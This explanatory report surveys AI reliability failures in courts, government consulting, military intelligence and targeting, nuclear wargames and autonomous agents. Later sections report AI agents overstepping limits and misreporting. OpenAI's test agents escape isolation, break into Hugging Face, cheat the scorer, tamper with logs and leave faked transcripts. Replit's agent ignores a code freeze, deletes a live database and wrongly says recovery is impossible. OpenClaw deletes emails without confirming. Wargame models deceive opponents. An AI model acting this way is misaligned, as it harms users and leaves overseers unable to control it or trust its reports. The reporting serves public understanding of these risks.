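The Stanford figures are now mostly out of date because the companies have changed their products. More recent evidence comes mostly from court orders, which show that the problem persists but not how common it is. In April 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dealt with a lawyer who admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel. According to AEI, eight fake cases in a Wyoming lawsuit came from an AI platform that the large law firm Morgan & Morgan had built for itself.

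The database is weak evidence that specialized tools are more reliable than ordinary chatbots, though they may be. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported that the database suggests they are, but Vaquill found that only 117 of the 587 lawyer entries name a tool. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 mention a legal product. Nobody knows how many briefs lawyers wrote with each.

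### Why fines and publicity haven't ended it

After Mata, the programmer Simon Willison guessed that the story would spread widely enough to keep other lawyers from making the same mistake. Willison (2025) called his own guess naive. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), another federal appeals court, wrote that despite the news stories and training, the problem "shows no sign of abating".

Most of the people in the database aren't lawyers, and someone fighting an eviction alone has little reason to read about sanctions. Liu and colleagues note that people who represent themselves often don't know that AI can invent cases. They also can't afford the commercial databases that would make it easy to check.

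One explanation for lawyers' AI errors is lack of time, and a lawyer who works alone has nobody else to check a brief the night before it is due. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, looked at 114 US cases up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the firms involved were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. Small practices make up most of the profession, so this doesn't prove that their lawyers are more careless than those at big firms. Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's oldest firms, apologized to a judge in April 2026 for about three dozen errors, some of which it called clerical, according to Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026).

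The penalties may also be too small and too unlikely to deter carelessness. Suppose a lawyer who charges $300 an hour needs two hours to check a brief. Skipping the check saves $600 worth of time. If skipping it carries a 2% risk of a $3,000 fine, the expected fine is only $60. Public embarrassment can do far more harm than the fine, but it also depends on someone noticing the error. Judges also differ in how they respond. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which the majority merely reminded a lawyer to take care, while a dissenting judge wanted sanctions.

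Overtrust explains the cases that are hardest to blame on ignorance. In one, a law clerk warned a Louisiana lawyer that a draft contained fabricated quotes. The lawyer asked Anthropic's Claude to fix them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotes that were false or misrepresented, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. In KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026), Charlotin says the trouble arises because AI is "just too good — but not perfect". The students in Skitka's study trusted their flight-simulator aid in much the same way.

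Training doesn't always keep AI errors out of court filings. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. When he learned that some quotations in his filing didn't exist, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500. All the cases he cited were real, so a program that only checks whether a case exists would have found nothing wrong. If better models stop inventing cases, a larger share of the remaining errors will be inaccurate descriptions of real ones, and someone has to read the case to catch them.

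### When the error is in the ruling

A lawyer's false citation has to get past an opponent and a judge before it affects the outcome. Many of the cases in the database are therefore near misses, though they still waste the court's time and the other side's money. An error in the judge's own ruling is more serious, because the ruling takes effect unless someone challenges it.

In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious errors, including made-up quotations. They later told Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity in the other. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual review. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* notes that such errors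 add to the workload of courts that already have too few judges.

Two withdrawn rulings are a very small share of the decisions that federal judges issue. But lawyers caught these errors for clients who had a reason to look for them, and someone without a lawyer might accept a faulty ruling. More than 60% of federal judges use AI tools, according to a Northwestern University survey cited by ComplexDiscovery, so similar mistakes could occur in many other cases.

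### A government report with made-up sources

AI errors have also appeared in reports that governments commissioned from consultants. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a system that automatically penalizes welfare recipients who don't meet requirements such as looking for work. After the department published the report in 2025, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited research that didn't exist. The report also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

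Deloitte agreed to refund the last installment of its fee and issued a corrected version, which disclosed that it had used GPT-4o. The firm didn't say that the model had caused the errors. The department said the findings and recommendations hadn't changed.

If the department is right, the errors did little direct damage. But references let readers check the findings, and neither the firm nor its client noticed that some of the cited sources did not exist. The report was also about software that affected people's income, so a wrong conclusion could have hurt thousands of people who would never have read the report.

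In Britain, a senior crown prosecutor also cited an invented case in the High Court, and the citation apparently came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search, according to a *Guardian* report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). She may therefore not have set out to use AI at all, and a rule about when staff may open a chatbot would not have prevented the mistake.

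### Power plants, pipelines and water

Nobody can undo a chemical release the way a court can later strike out a false citation. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from Australia, Britain and several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the hardware and software that run physical equipment, such as valves in a water plant or switches in a power grid.

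The agencies accept that AI can help operators with tasks such as predicting when a machine will need repair. But they think AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and that language models "almost certainly" should not make safety decisions in these settings. They want a human in the loop for important actions and a way to switch to a safe state or manual control when the AI fails. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skill to run the plant without it.

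This advice is very close to what the reliability critics have been saying, and it comes from agencies with no stake in the public debate about superintelligence. But operators are free to ignore it, and the human review it recommends has a known weakness. Experiments on automation bias suggest that an operator who has watched a system give correct readings for a year may be slow to notice when it misses a leak.

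There are very few recorded cases of AI error causing an infrastructure failure. There seems to be no well-documented public case in which a language model's mistake blacked out a city or contaminated its water. The nearest example is the San Francisco power outage that stopped Waymo's taxis, but the grid failed first. The agencies' warning is therefore based on what is known about the models and about industrial accidents, rather than on past infrastructure failures caused by AI.

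The public record of AI errors in infrastructure may be thin because operators have been cautious, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. It may also be thin because failures stay private, since a utility that catches a bad recommendation in time has little reason to announce it. The two explanations call for different policies, and the public record doesn't show which is right. If regulators required utilities to report near misses involving AI, as airlines do for errors in flight, they could find out which explanation is closer to the truth before a serious accident happens.

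## AI in military intelligence, targeting and nuclear command

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. Because of a chatbot's mistake, the report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. US forces were preparing to board the ship before anyone noticed the error. The incident became public that September only because people who knew about it spoke to CNN.

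### The Chinese ship

The error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then had AI turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely, discovered AI had helped produce it, and stopped the operation.

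The analyst had the first chance to catch the mistake, by comparing the chatbot's answer with the intelligence behind it. Nobody has reported whether the analyst made that comparison. Defense One (2026) cites Princeton research in which a chatbot's flattery gave people false confidence and reinforced their existing beliefs. That would be a particular problem for an analyst who already suspected the ship.

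Using AI a second time made the mistake harder to catch. A chatbot's raw answer might have made a commander suspicious, but a standard report looks the same whether a person or a program reached the conclusion. The US government also has no single standard for checking AI-generated information, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, so the officers who received the report may have had no reason to ask where it came from.

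The last check worked, but it isn't clear why officials made it. If they always re-examine the evidence before boarding a foreign ship, the military's safeguards are better than the headlines suggest. If one person happened to have doubts, the military was lucky. The difference matters because this was not the only such error, according to one source who spoke to CNN.

The whole account comes from unnamed sources. Four described the move to intercept the ship, and two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board. CNN couldn't find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The Pentagon didn't respond to CNN and doesn't appear to have confirmed or denied the story since. Three senior Democratic senators sent a letter asking for inspector-general investigations, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI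 failures* (2026), and two House Democrats cited the incident in an October letter to the president. Both letters relied on press reports, so they don't corroborate the story.

Intelligence agencies made this kind of mistake long before chatbots. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed it for weeks, but an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none on board. One of CNN's sources said that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." AI probably increases the number of mistaken reports, because analysts can write them much faster.

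Another source said the false report "almost started a war". Boarding the ship would have caused a serious crisis, but a worse American mistake didn't lead to war in 1999, when a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Intelligence officials had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav military supply office. The risk may have been higher in 2026, since a war was already under way in the region and China is much more powerful than it was in 1999.

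### How widely the US military uses AI

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to give about 3 million military and civilian personnel access to AI at every level of classification. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* reports that more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, and entered tens of millions of prompts within five months.

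That is over 40% of the workforce, but most of them can't have used it heavily, since even 90 million prompts would be only about 70 per person over five months. A request to shorten an email also counts the same in these figures as a question about a ship's cargo, so we can infer little from them about how much authority the military has delegated. But even rare errors add up at this scale. If one prompt in 100,000 led to a serious unnoticed mistake, 50 million prompts would lead to 500.

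Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth after reports that xAI's Grok would get access to classified networks (Perlo, 2026, *Warren demands Hegseth share information about xAI's access to classified networks*). She feared that Grok could leak secrets or give answers based on biased or inaccurate data.

The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) reports that in December 2025 President Donald Trump asked Grok how Venezuelans might react if US forces captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok reportedly answered that many would welcome it. US forces captured Maduro weeks later. There is no evidence that the answer influenced the operation, but such a question is especially unsuitable for an unreliable adviser because nobody can check the answer until after the operation.

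### Lavender and the twenty-second review

An error in choosing whom to attack can kill people directly. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on a system called Lavender, citing six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said it scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 as suspects. After staff checked a sample of several hundred and found the system right about 90% of the time, the officers said, the army allowed them to treat its output almost like an order.

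If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. According to the report, they included police officers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name or used a phone that had once belonged to one. Officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorizing a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. At that pace, one officer could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours. This check would catch a mistake only if Lavender had marked a woman, so it would miss a man marked because he shared a militant's name.

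Israel's military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts must examine each target independently. The officers' account is detailed and consistent with the experiments on automation bias, but all six officers are anonymous. No outside body has audited the system, so the public can't tell which description is more accurate.

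Even if the officers are right, Lavender's errors explain only part of the civilian deaths. The officers also said the army permitted strikes that would kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, a rule that would have applied even if Lavender had made no errors.

### The school in Minab

Early in the 2026 war, a US missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* puts the toll at 123 children, while other reports put total deaths above 150. Many people suspected AI, but *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans.

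According to Air Force Times, people briefed on the early findings said the military had produced the coordinates from outdated intelligence that didn't show the school. If so, the error came from old data, not a hallucination. A program that accurately repeats an old record is working as intended, and better AI would not help unless someone updated the record or the program could detect that it was out of date.

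AI may still have contributed by speeding up the campaign. In the first 24 hours, software generated hundreds of coordinates and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets, about one every 86 seconds. Many teams work at once, so checking each target could have taken longer than that. But adding targets without adding reviewers means each target gets less attention. Members of Congress asked whether a person had verified this target, and Air Force Times reported that they were still waiting for an official explanation.

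Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI efforts, said there is no excuse for a command that doesn't verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder. He also said that targeting had declined as a profession over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. The shortage of good reviewers therefore began before the military had language models.

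Official investigations may not resolve much publicly. The US Defense Department's Office of Inspector General lists a February 2026 evaluation of how the US geospatial intelligence agency integrated Maven, the military's main AI targeting program, but the report is classified.

### The argument against commercial models

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer and chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks the military shouldn't build these systems on commercial AI at all. She argued this with Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker in *Mind the Gap* (2024). Companies train their models on text from the internet, which includes personal information that could help an army identify and track people. An enemy can plant misleading material in the same public sources, or study a widely available model for weaknesses that the military's version shares.

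They also argued that policymakers were so worried about chatbots helping terrorists build weapons that they neglected the AI already being used for surveillance and targeting. They proposed keeping military systems separate from commercial models and personal data.

A former senior official's comment to CNN suggests that the military is far from this kind of separation. The official called the government's internal tools "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. Separation would make it harder for an enemy to tamper with the data, but it wouldn't have updated the record of the school in Minab. It would also be expensive, and a model trained on much less text would probably be less capable.

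### Why Anthropic refused

Anthropic was willing to sell its models to the military but prohibited two uses. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's model Claude was until recently the only AI model authorized in classified settings, and that the company would not allow it to be used for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Unlike the objection to surveillance, the objection to weapons was mostly about reliability. In a statement on February 26, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that today's leading AI systems are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be vital to national defense.

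The Pentagon insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When talks failed, Trump ordered the federal government to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which bars contractors from using its products for military work. A letter about the decision from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren cites the statute on such risks. The statute concerns adversaries who might sabotage or subvert a system, so it is an odd fit for an American company that openly stated a limit. Steven Feldstein, who studies military AI at the Carnegie Endowment, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the dispute was as much about politics as about military use.

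The Pentagon reasonably argues that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how a country fights. But a manufacturer often knows best where its product fails, and it can refuse to sell that product for an untested purpose without dictating strategy.

Anthropic's limit on weapons was also narrower than the dispute suggested. The military used Claude in its attack on Iran even after Trump's order, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*. Lyngaas reported in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that tools such as Claude sifted data to flag possible targets for commanders. Anthropic's rule allows this as long as a person makes the decision. It would presumably have allowed Lavender, with its twenty-second reviews, and it would not have prevented the false report about the Chinese ship. If people are poor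 at catching a machine's errors, banning only full autonomy leaves most of the danger in place.

### The case for military AI

Waiting for a person to approve each shot can mean losing. A warship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, and navies have used automatic defenses for decades. The Pentagon wants AI to speed up decisions throughout the military, partly because it fears that China will do so first. The need for speed is a much weaker justification for how the analyst handled the Chinese ship, because nobody needed to identify the cargo within seconds. A slower look at the evidence prevented a crisis.

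Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, thinks AI could also save civilians. In 2021, as vice chair of a national commission on AI, he said he expected autonomous weapons to misidentify targets less often than people do. He called it "a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis".

People make fatal mistakes even with good equipment. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew thought the plane was descending toward them, although the ship's system had correctly recorded that it was climbing. But automatic identification also fails. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait classified a British jet as an enemy missile. The battery's crew had very little time to question the classification and shot the jet down, killing both airmen.

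Work called his idea a hypothesis. Testing it would require comparing the error rates of people and machines on the same targets, much as Waymo's crashes can be compared with those of human drivers. No army has published such a comparison for its language models. Better identification also doesn't guarantee fewer deaths, because an army that halves its error rate but attacks four times as many targets will make twice as many mistakes. The army might argue that the extra strikes would end the war sooner, but that benefit would come from speed, not from sparing civilians.

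Automation might also strengthen deterrence. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites experimental work by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems can be more credible because they reduce human control. An enemy might hope that a president would hesitate to retaliate, but has less reason to if retaliation is automatic. Reduced human control would be disastrous after a false alarm, however, because hesitation could prevent a mistaken strike.

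### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Nobody is known to have let a language model decide on a nuclear strike, so researchers have studied how models behave in wargames. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues reported one of the first such experiments in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, reported a more recent one in *AI Arms and Influence*.

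| | Rivera and colleagues | *AI Arms and Influence* |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4, GPT-4 without safety training, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash |
| Players | Eight imaginary countries, all run by the same model | Two nuclear powers, each run by a model |
| Length | 14 turns per game | 21 games with 329 turns in total |
| Choices | 27 actions, from negotiation to nuclear attack | A ladder from surrender to all-out nuclear war |
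| Main result | All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly | At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games |

Rivera and colleagues started some games with an invasion or a cyberattack and others with no crisis at all. The models built up their arsenals and escalated even in the peaceful games. Nuclear attacks were rare. The version of GPT-4 without safety training was the most erratic, and its stated reason for one nuclear attack was that many countries, including its own, had nuclear weapons, so it should use them. Every model in the study is now obsolete, but Payne's results show that newer ones don't necessarily behave more peacefully.

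In Payne's games, each model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced what it intended to do and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The models often used this to deceive each other. None surrendered or made real concessions, though they sometimes reduced the level of violence. All-out nuclear war was rare. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive in games with a deadline.

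The change in GPT-5.2's behavior is a reliability problem, because an adviser that seems cautious in testing could recommend something very different under time pressure. Payne's other results fit the reliability critics' argument less well than they seem to. His models reasoned skillfully about their opponents and still used nuclear weapons, without misreading the situation or forgetting the rules. That is closer to what people who warn about highly capable AI would predict.

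There are good reasons to doubt that the games predict real behavior. A model that can identify the scenario as a game may choose the dramatic moves common in the novels and strategy books it was trained on. Rules that reward gaining territory before a deadline also encourage players to take risks. And real governments have many officials who can object, delay or resign. Payne told *New Scientist* that he doesn't think anyone is realistically handing control of nuclear weapons to machines.

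The 95% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what people would have done in the same games. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, and asked language models to simulate such teams. The models and the experts agreed on many decisions, but the models could be more aggressive, and small changes to the scenario greatly affected the models' decisions. People in a game know that nobody will die, so this comparison doesn't show how the experts or the models would act in a real crisis.

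A more realistic worry is that leaders will ask a model for advice. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy expert at Princeton, told *New Scientist* that very short timelines could give military planners stronger reasons to rely on AI. The wargames are useful evidence against trusting such advice without further testing, but they are weak evidence of how likely nuclear war is.

### The false alarm of 1983

Nuclear warning systems made dangerous mistakes decades before language models existed. On September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and ground radar showed no missiles. He reported a false alarm, although he later said he had been far from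 certain. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently triggered the warnings.

Petrov didn't control any missiles, and his superiors might also have doubted the alarm, so it goes too far to say that he alone prevented a nuclear war. But his case shows what a human in the loop needs to be useful. He had a second source of evidence, and he knew the warning came from a new machine. The officers who received the report about the Chinese ship apparently didn't know that its conclusion came from a chatbot.

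Most nuclear alarms will be false even if the warning system is very good, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a system detects every attack and gives a false alarm on only one day in 1,000, while the chance of a real attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000. It would give about 100 false alarms for each real one. An officer who believed its alarms because it was right 99.9% of the time would be wrong about roughly 99% of them.

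### What governments have promised

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first such joint statement by the two countries' leaders, but it isn't a treaty and has no means of verification. It also covers only the decision itself, so a president could still order a nuclear strike based on a false report from an AI system.

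The framework that accompanied Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 went further. It prohibited agencies from removing the human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the rule to the stage at which Petrov caught the error. In June 2026 Trump replaced the memorandum with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which aims to speed up the use of AI in national security.

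Experts disagree about how cautious the new policy is. EPIC, a privacy group, thinks it professes support for civil liberties but gives agencies little guidance on protecting them. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the policy and an executive order from the same week as a turn toward more careful control. Both could be right, since a government can worry about the security of powerful models and still want its own agencies to use them quickly.

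One provision of the memorandum may discourage suppliers from refusing uses they consider unsafe. It directs agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policy, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). After what happened to Anthropic, another company might hesitate to say its model isn't reliable enough for a weapon.

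Congress has set a weaker limit that a president can't revoke alone. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, it declared that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. The provision is a statement of policy and carries no penalties. A stricter bill from 2023 would have banned federal spending on any system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but it never became law.

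The main rule for conventional weapons is a 2023 Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons, but it doesn't ban them or require a person to approve each strike. The law firm Crowell & Moring expected the Pentagon to revise the directive soon, perhaps radically.

Even if AI were kept out of the launch order, the military could still use it in other nuclear work. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* reports that an internal Pentagon memo hinted that the military was using Anthropic's AI in work on nuclear weapons and missile defense. That work could range from summarizing maintenance records to analyzing a possible attack. Someone would probably have time to correct a mistake in the records, but might not have time to correct one in the analysis of an attack, because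 a land-based missile takes only about 30 minutes to travel between Russia and the United States.

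## AI agents given real permissions

A chatbot's mistake usually does no harm until a person acts on it, as officers did with the false report about the Chinese ship. An AI agent with permission to send emails, change files or spend money can act on its own mistake before anyone sees it.

OpenClaw, an agent that became popular in early 2026, shows how much access people are willing to give AI. Peter Steinberger, an independent programmer, released it as free software that people run on their own computers. It uses existing language models, so it makes the same kinds of errors. According to United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* (2026), it runs continuously in the background, reading files, sending emails and executing commands while its owner sleeps. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, reported that OpenClaw had started deleting her emails even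 though she had told it to confirm before acting.

### How small errors add up

A long task gives an agent many chances to go wrong. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a single failure ruins the task, the chance of completing *n* steps is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
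| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

According to Internet Safety Labs, Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, uses the 30-step figure in the first row to warn about agents.

Real agents can do much better than this because they notice and repair some of their mistakes. A programming agent can run its code, get an error message and try again. If an agent with a 99% success rate per step repairs nine out of ten mistakes, only one step in 1,000 leaves a lasting error, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper in which METR introduced its time horizons, found that agents could do longer tasks mainly because they had become more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

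Some mistakes can't be repaired, though. Suppose ten of the 100 steps are irreversible, such as sending a payment, and the agent repairs every mistake on the other 90. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it would make at least one irreversible mistake in about 10% of tasks. A person who checked only those ten steps could prevent most of the harm, provided they caught the errors.

The steps also depend on one another, so an agent that misreads a request at the start may carry out every later step correctly but on the wrong file.

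### Succeeding half the time and four times in five

A time horizon always refers to a particular success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives two horizons for each model, based on over a hundred software tasks. The 50% horizon is the length of task that a model should complete half the time, and the 80% horizon is the length it should complete four times in five.

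Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only a little over one hour. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested a month later, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, but METR considers its tests unreliable beyond that length.

This gap is much wider than compounding error would produce. If mistakes occurred at a steady rate, a 50% chance of completing a 12-hour task would imply a 94% chance of completing a one-hour task, but the measured chance was about 80%. This is probably because length isn't the only thing that makes a task hard. An agent may fail at some short tasks however often it tries, and complete some long ones easily.

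METR fits a curve in which the odds of success rise by a fixed factor each time the task becomes 12 times shorter. For Opus 4.6, the odds were even on 12-hour tasks and about 4 to 1 on one-hour tasks, so they should be about 16 to 1, or 94%, on five-minute tasks. A few faulty test tasks could distort this extrapolation, but it suggests that a bank that can't tolerate one failure in 20 should be reluctant to let such an agent do even very short tasks unchecked.

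### Knowing which answers to check

An agent that fails one time in five would be much less of a problem if it could flag its failures to the user. Rabanser and colleagues call this ability "discrimination", meaning that an agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. It differs from calibration, which is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate.

An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and states 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help the user decide which tasks to check. That requires discrimination, which means being more confident on tasks the agent gets right than on tasks it gets wrong. Unlike calibration, discrimination has generally improved on only one of the two sets of tasks, simulated airline customer service. On the other, which involved web research and handling files, it hasn't improved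 and has become worse in some of the newest models.

Overall reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely at all in the more open-ended research tasks. Rabanser and colleagues tentatively suggest that this is because structured work makes consistent behavior easier. If they are right, a company would be wise to give an agent a narrow job with fixed procedures before giving it broad access and freedom.

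Some of the agents' apparent unreliability came from errors in the test. Other researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks in the original airline set. When Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks, the agents' accuracy and calibration improved, because the faulty answer key had marked some confident, correct work as wrong. Consistency didn't reliably improve, so the agents' inconsistency seems to be real.

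The most common rule violation in the airline tasks was a financial error, such as charging or refunding the wrong amount. Serious violations were rare, but Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall score so that good performance elsewhere couldn't hide them. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would have an excellent average. The researchers suggest that companies set minimum scores an agent must reach before it leaves a trial, with higher minimums for agents that work without supervision.

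### Warnings about autonomy and access

In February 2025, before agents were widespread, the computer scientist Margaret Mitchell (not the Melanie Mitchell who wrote about common sense) and three colleagues published *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). They distinguished levels of autonomy, from programs in which the model's output has no effect on what the software does next to programs in which the model writes and runs its own code without limits set by the user. They thought the risks to people grow with each level of control that people give up, and they argued that agents at the last level should never be developed.

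Their proposal allows agents that work within fixed limits, and it doesn't depend on any particular error rate. Its weakness is that full autonomy is hard to define in practice. If a user sets limits for an agent but approves every request to exceed them, the agent is in effect fully autonomous.

Whittaker's main concern is private data. To book a concert and tell your friends about it, an agent might need access to your browser, credit card, calendar and messages. beSpacific quotes her as saying at a conference in March 2025 that it would need "something that looks like root permission", which is the highest level of control over a device. She also thought the data would almost certainly go to a company's servers, because a powerful model couldn't run on a phone.

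Ordinary apps have much less access. Signal, for example, can't read a user's calendar, she told Computer Weekly that July. Its encryption protects messages as they travel between phones, but an agent with access to the whole phone can read them after they arrive, and so can anyone who hijacks the agent. So at Davos in January 2026 she called integrating agents more deeply into devices "pretty perilous" for services like hers, Slashdot reported.

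Much of this objection would apply even to an agent that never made a mistake, since it would still expose your messages by sending them to a company's servers. Better reliability would help only with hijacking, which works partly because language models are bad at telling their owner's instructions apart from other text.

When OpenClaw took off, Marcus compared it to AutoGPT in *OpenClaw (a.k.a. Moltbot) is everywhere all at once*. AutoGPT, a 2023 agent that he had warned the US Senate about, often got stuck in loops or reported finishing tasks that it hadn't finished, and people soon lost patience with it. Marcus expected OpenClaw to make similar errors, but he worried more about security, because people were giving it their passwords and files. A stranger could hide instructions in a web page or message, and the agent might follow them. He advised anyone who cared about their data not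 to use OpenClaw.

AutoGPT did little harm because it worked too badly to last. OpenClaw was more dangerous partly because it worked better.

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, a company whose software lets people build programs by describing what they want. He had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted a live database of records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025).

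The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. He tried anyway and got it back. If he had believed the agent, the first mistake, which took a few seconds, could have caused a permanent loss. He told Fortune that he should have challenged the claim, and that he had learned not to rely on what the agent said about its own actions.

Many reports of the incident repeated the agent's statement that it had "panicked". A language model produces explanations of its behavior the same way it produces any other text, so the statement is very weak evidence of what went wrong. The more useful explanation is that the freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still delete the data.

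Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating the databases that programmers experiment on from the ones their customers use. It also improved its tools for restoring data and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Masad promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, NDTV reported. Separating the databases greatly reduces the damage an error can do, though it doesn't make the agent more reliable.

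### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure its agents' hacking ability. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, and stayed active there for four and a half days. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions. Margaret Mitchell and her colleagues had worked at Hugging Face when they wrote their warning.

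*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a coordinated attack that agents organized on an unauthorized message board and carried out over several days. About 1,200 agents used the board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 joined the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. OpenAI let three outside researchers work in its offices for a total of six days to find out what the agents had done.

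The agents seem to have been trying to get a better score. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary that within four hours they had found a way to cheat on every task in the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked.

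OpenAI realized only on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. The agents' records were also an unreliable guide to what they had done. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts investigators examined were fake.

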